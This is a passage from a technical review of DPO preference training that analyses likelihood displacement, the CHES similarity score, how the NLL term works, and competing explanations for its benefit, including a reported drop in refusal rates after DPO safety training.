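The danger depends on which responses gain probability when the preferred one loses it. Razin and colleagues call likelihood displacement benign if the responses that gain are about as good as the preferred one, and catastrophic if they are much worse. They tested it with prompts that ask whether the model agrees with a statement, to which it replies with a single token. After one pass of SFT on the preferred tokens, they ran DPO on one prompt at a time. Here are some results, averaged over ten prompts:

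| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred token's probability | Notable tokens that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | Yes over No | 0.99 to 0.03 | Other forms of "yes" |
| Llama-3-8B | Sure over Yes | 0.98 to 0.39 | Other forms of "sure"; "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| OLMo-1B | No over Never | 0.85 to 0.01 | "No" after a space; forms of "yes" |
| Gemma-2B | No over Never | 0.65 to 0.44 | Other forms of "no"; "yes", "Yeah" |

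The first row has the largest fall, but the probability moved to harmless variants such as lowercase "yes". In the second row, the fall was smaller, but tokens with the opposite meaning gained probability. The size of the fall therefore doesn't show how much harm it did.

Razin and colleagues trace the problem to how a language model represents tokens. The model computes a hidden vector from the text so far and scores each possible next token by the dot product of that vector and the token's own vector. If only the hidden vector changes, a DPO step moves it in the direction of the preferred token's vector minus the rejected token's vector.

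Suppose the token vectors are (−1, 0) for "No", (−2, 1) for "Never" and (1, 0) for "Yes". Training the model to prefer "No" over "Never" moves the hidden vector in the direction of the difference between their vectors, (1, −1). Adding this difference once changes the score of "No" by −1, "Never" by −3 and "Yes" by +1. This raises "No" relative to "Never", as intended, but also raises "Yes" relative to both. "No" and "Never" both express disagreement, and subtracting one vector from the other largely removes that shared meaning.

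Once "Yes" has gained probability, the NLL term pulls back towards "No", but it may act too late if its weight is small. In this example, its pull is at most 2η, while DPO's push towards "Yes" is the weight w, which starts at 0.5 and shrinks as the margin grows. With η = 0.005, the NLL term can't reverse the shift until w is below 0.01, which requires a margin of about 4.6. With η = 10, as in recipes that give the summed NLL a weight of 1 and set β = 0.1, it takes effect much earlier.

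For longer responses, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the centered hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score,

CHES = h⁺·h⁻ − ‖h⁺‖²,

where h⁺ is the sum of the hidden vectors from which the model predicts each token of the preferred response, and h⁻ is the same sum for the rejected response. A high score means that the two responses are similar in the model's representation. Their theory treats the hidden vectors as freely adjustable, which is a simplification, but the score also identified the pairs that contributed most to displacement in UltraFeedback and another preference dataset.

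The effect can undermine safety training. When Razin and colleagues used DPO to teach Llama-3-8B-Instruct to refuse unsafe requests, its refusal rate on the SORRY-Bench test fell from 74.4% to 33.4%. Probability had moved from the preferred refusals to answers that complied. Removing the pairs with high CHES scores prevented this more effectively than adding an SFT term to the loss.

The analysis finds that an SFT term reduces displacement, but the refusal experiment shows that adding one can be less useful than choosing better pairs. Removing data fixed the problem in that experiment, which suggests that a shortage of comparisons was not the cause.

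### Comparisons with newer methods

Later work on pessimistic methods provides little evidence about the NLL term. Huang and colleagues left DPO+NLL out of their χPO experiments, and Barla and colleagues compared PEPO only with a version of DPO+NLL that also imitates rejected responses. The theory allows that version because the data cover its baseline, but the usual version imitates only preferred responses.

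Developers have adopted the loss term for practical reasons. Shi and colleagues list Llama 3.1 and NVIDIA's Nemotron among the models trained with a scaled NLL loss on preferred responses, and say it is meant to preserve the desired format and prevent a drop in likelihood. Its adoption suggests that developers find it useful, but their reasons don't depend on a worst-case reward.

### Rival explanations of the benefit

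At least three explanations are compatible with an improvement over DPO. The simplest is that the preferred responses are good, so the model benefits from imitating them. Another is that the NLL term changes the direction of the gradient and stops probability from moving to unrelated or opposite responses. The third, pessimism, is that the term lowers the estimated rewards of responses that the comparisons provide little information about.

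The last two overlap. Liu and colleagues derive the change in gradient direction from the reward penalty, so it is the way their pessimism acts during training. But the change could also help for reasons unrelated to statistical uncertainty, such as the similarity between "No" and "Never". The explanations make different predictions when the data change:

| Change | Imitation of good data | Gradient direction | Pessimism |
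|---|---|---|---|
| Preferred responses become worse than the policy's own | The term becomes harmful | It still helps if probability would otherwise go to something worse | A small η still protects against poorly covered responses, but the policy may only match what the data cover |
| Many more pairs of the same kind | The benefit remains | The benefit remains if the pairs still contain similar responses | The best η shrinks roughly as 1/√N |
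| Comparisons cover every response the policy might give | Little change | The benefit shrinks, because the preference loss can correct the shift | The benefit shrinks |
| The term imitates reference responses instead of preferred ones | The benefit disappears | The term supports ordinary responses, but not the preferred one in particular | The term still helps if the data cover those responses |

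Imitation is a plausible explanation for the results on mathematics and multiple-choice questions, where the preferred answer is often or always correct. But it does not fully explain the ablation by Pang and colleagues, in which SFT alone and SFT followed by DPO both did much worse than the combined loss. It also fits poorly with the tiny weight in the chat experiments, where η = 0.005 raises the gradient's coefficient on the preferred response only from 0.5 to 0.505 at the start of training. The SFT term matters more later, when the DPO gradient has shrunk, or when the gradients of two similar responses largely cancel.

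The "No" and "Never" experiment favours the explanation based on gradient direction. The model had just learned the preferred token through SFT, and DPO then trained it on a single comparison with a clear label. Probability still moved to the opposite answer, "Yes", because of how the network represents the tokens. Pessimism also predicts that the NLL term would help, since no comparison involves "Yes" and a worst-case reward could therefore assign it a low value. But pessimism alone does not predict that the problem is worst for pairs with similar representations.

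The bandit experiments of Mei and colleagues come closest to isolating the effect of pessimism, because their term imitated a reference policy that carried no information about the rewards. One could run a similar test on a language model by applying the NLL term to the reference model's own answers, which Liu and colleagues mention as an alternative baseline, and measuring whether quality declines later in training than it does under DPO.

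The theorem also predicts that, if the reward class and the range of rewards stay the same, η should be about three times as large for 7,000 pairs as for 60,000. Liu and colleagues selected 0.005 for both of their datasets, whose sizes differ roughly ninefold. This is only weak evidence against the predicted scaling, because the two experiments also used different models and the search over η may have been coarse. Training one model on nested subsets of a single dataset, with several values of η for each subset, would test the prediction more directly.
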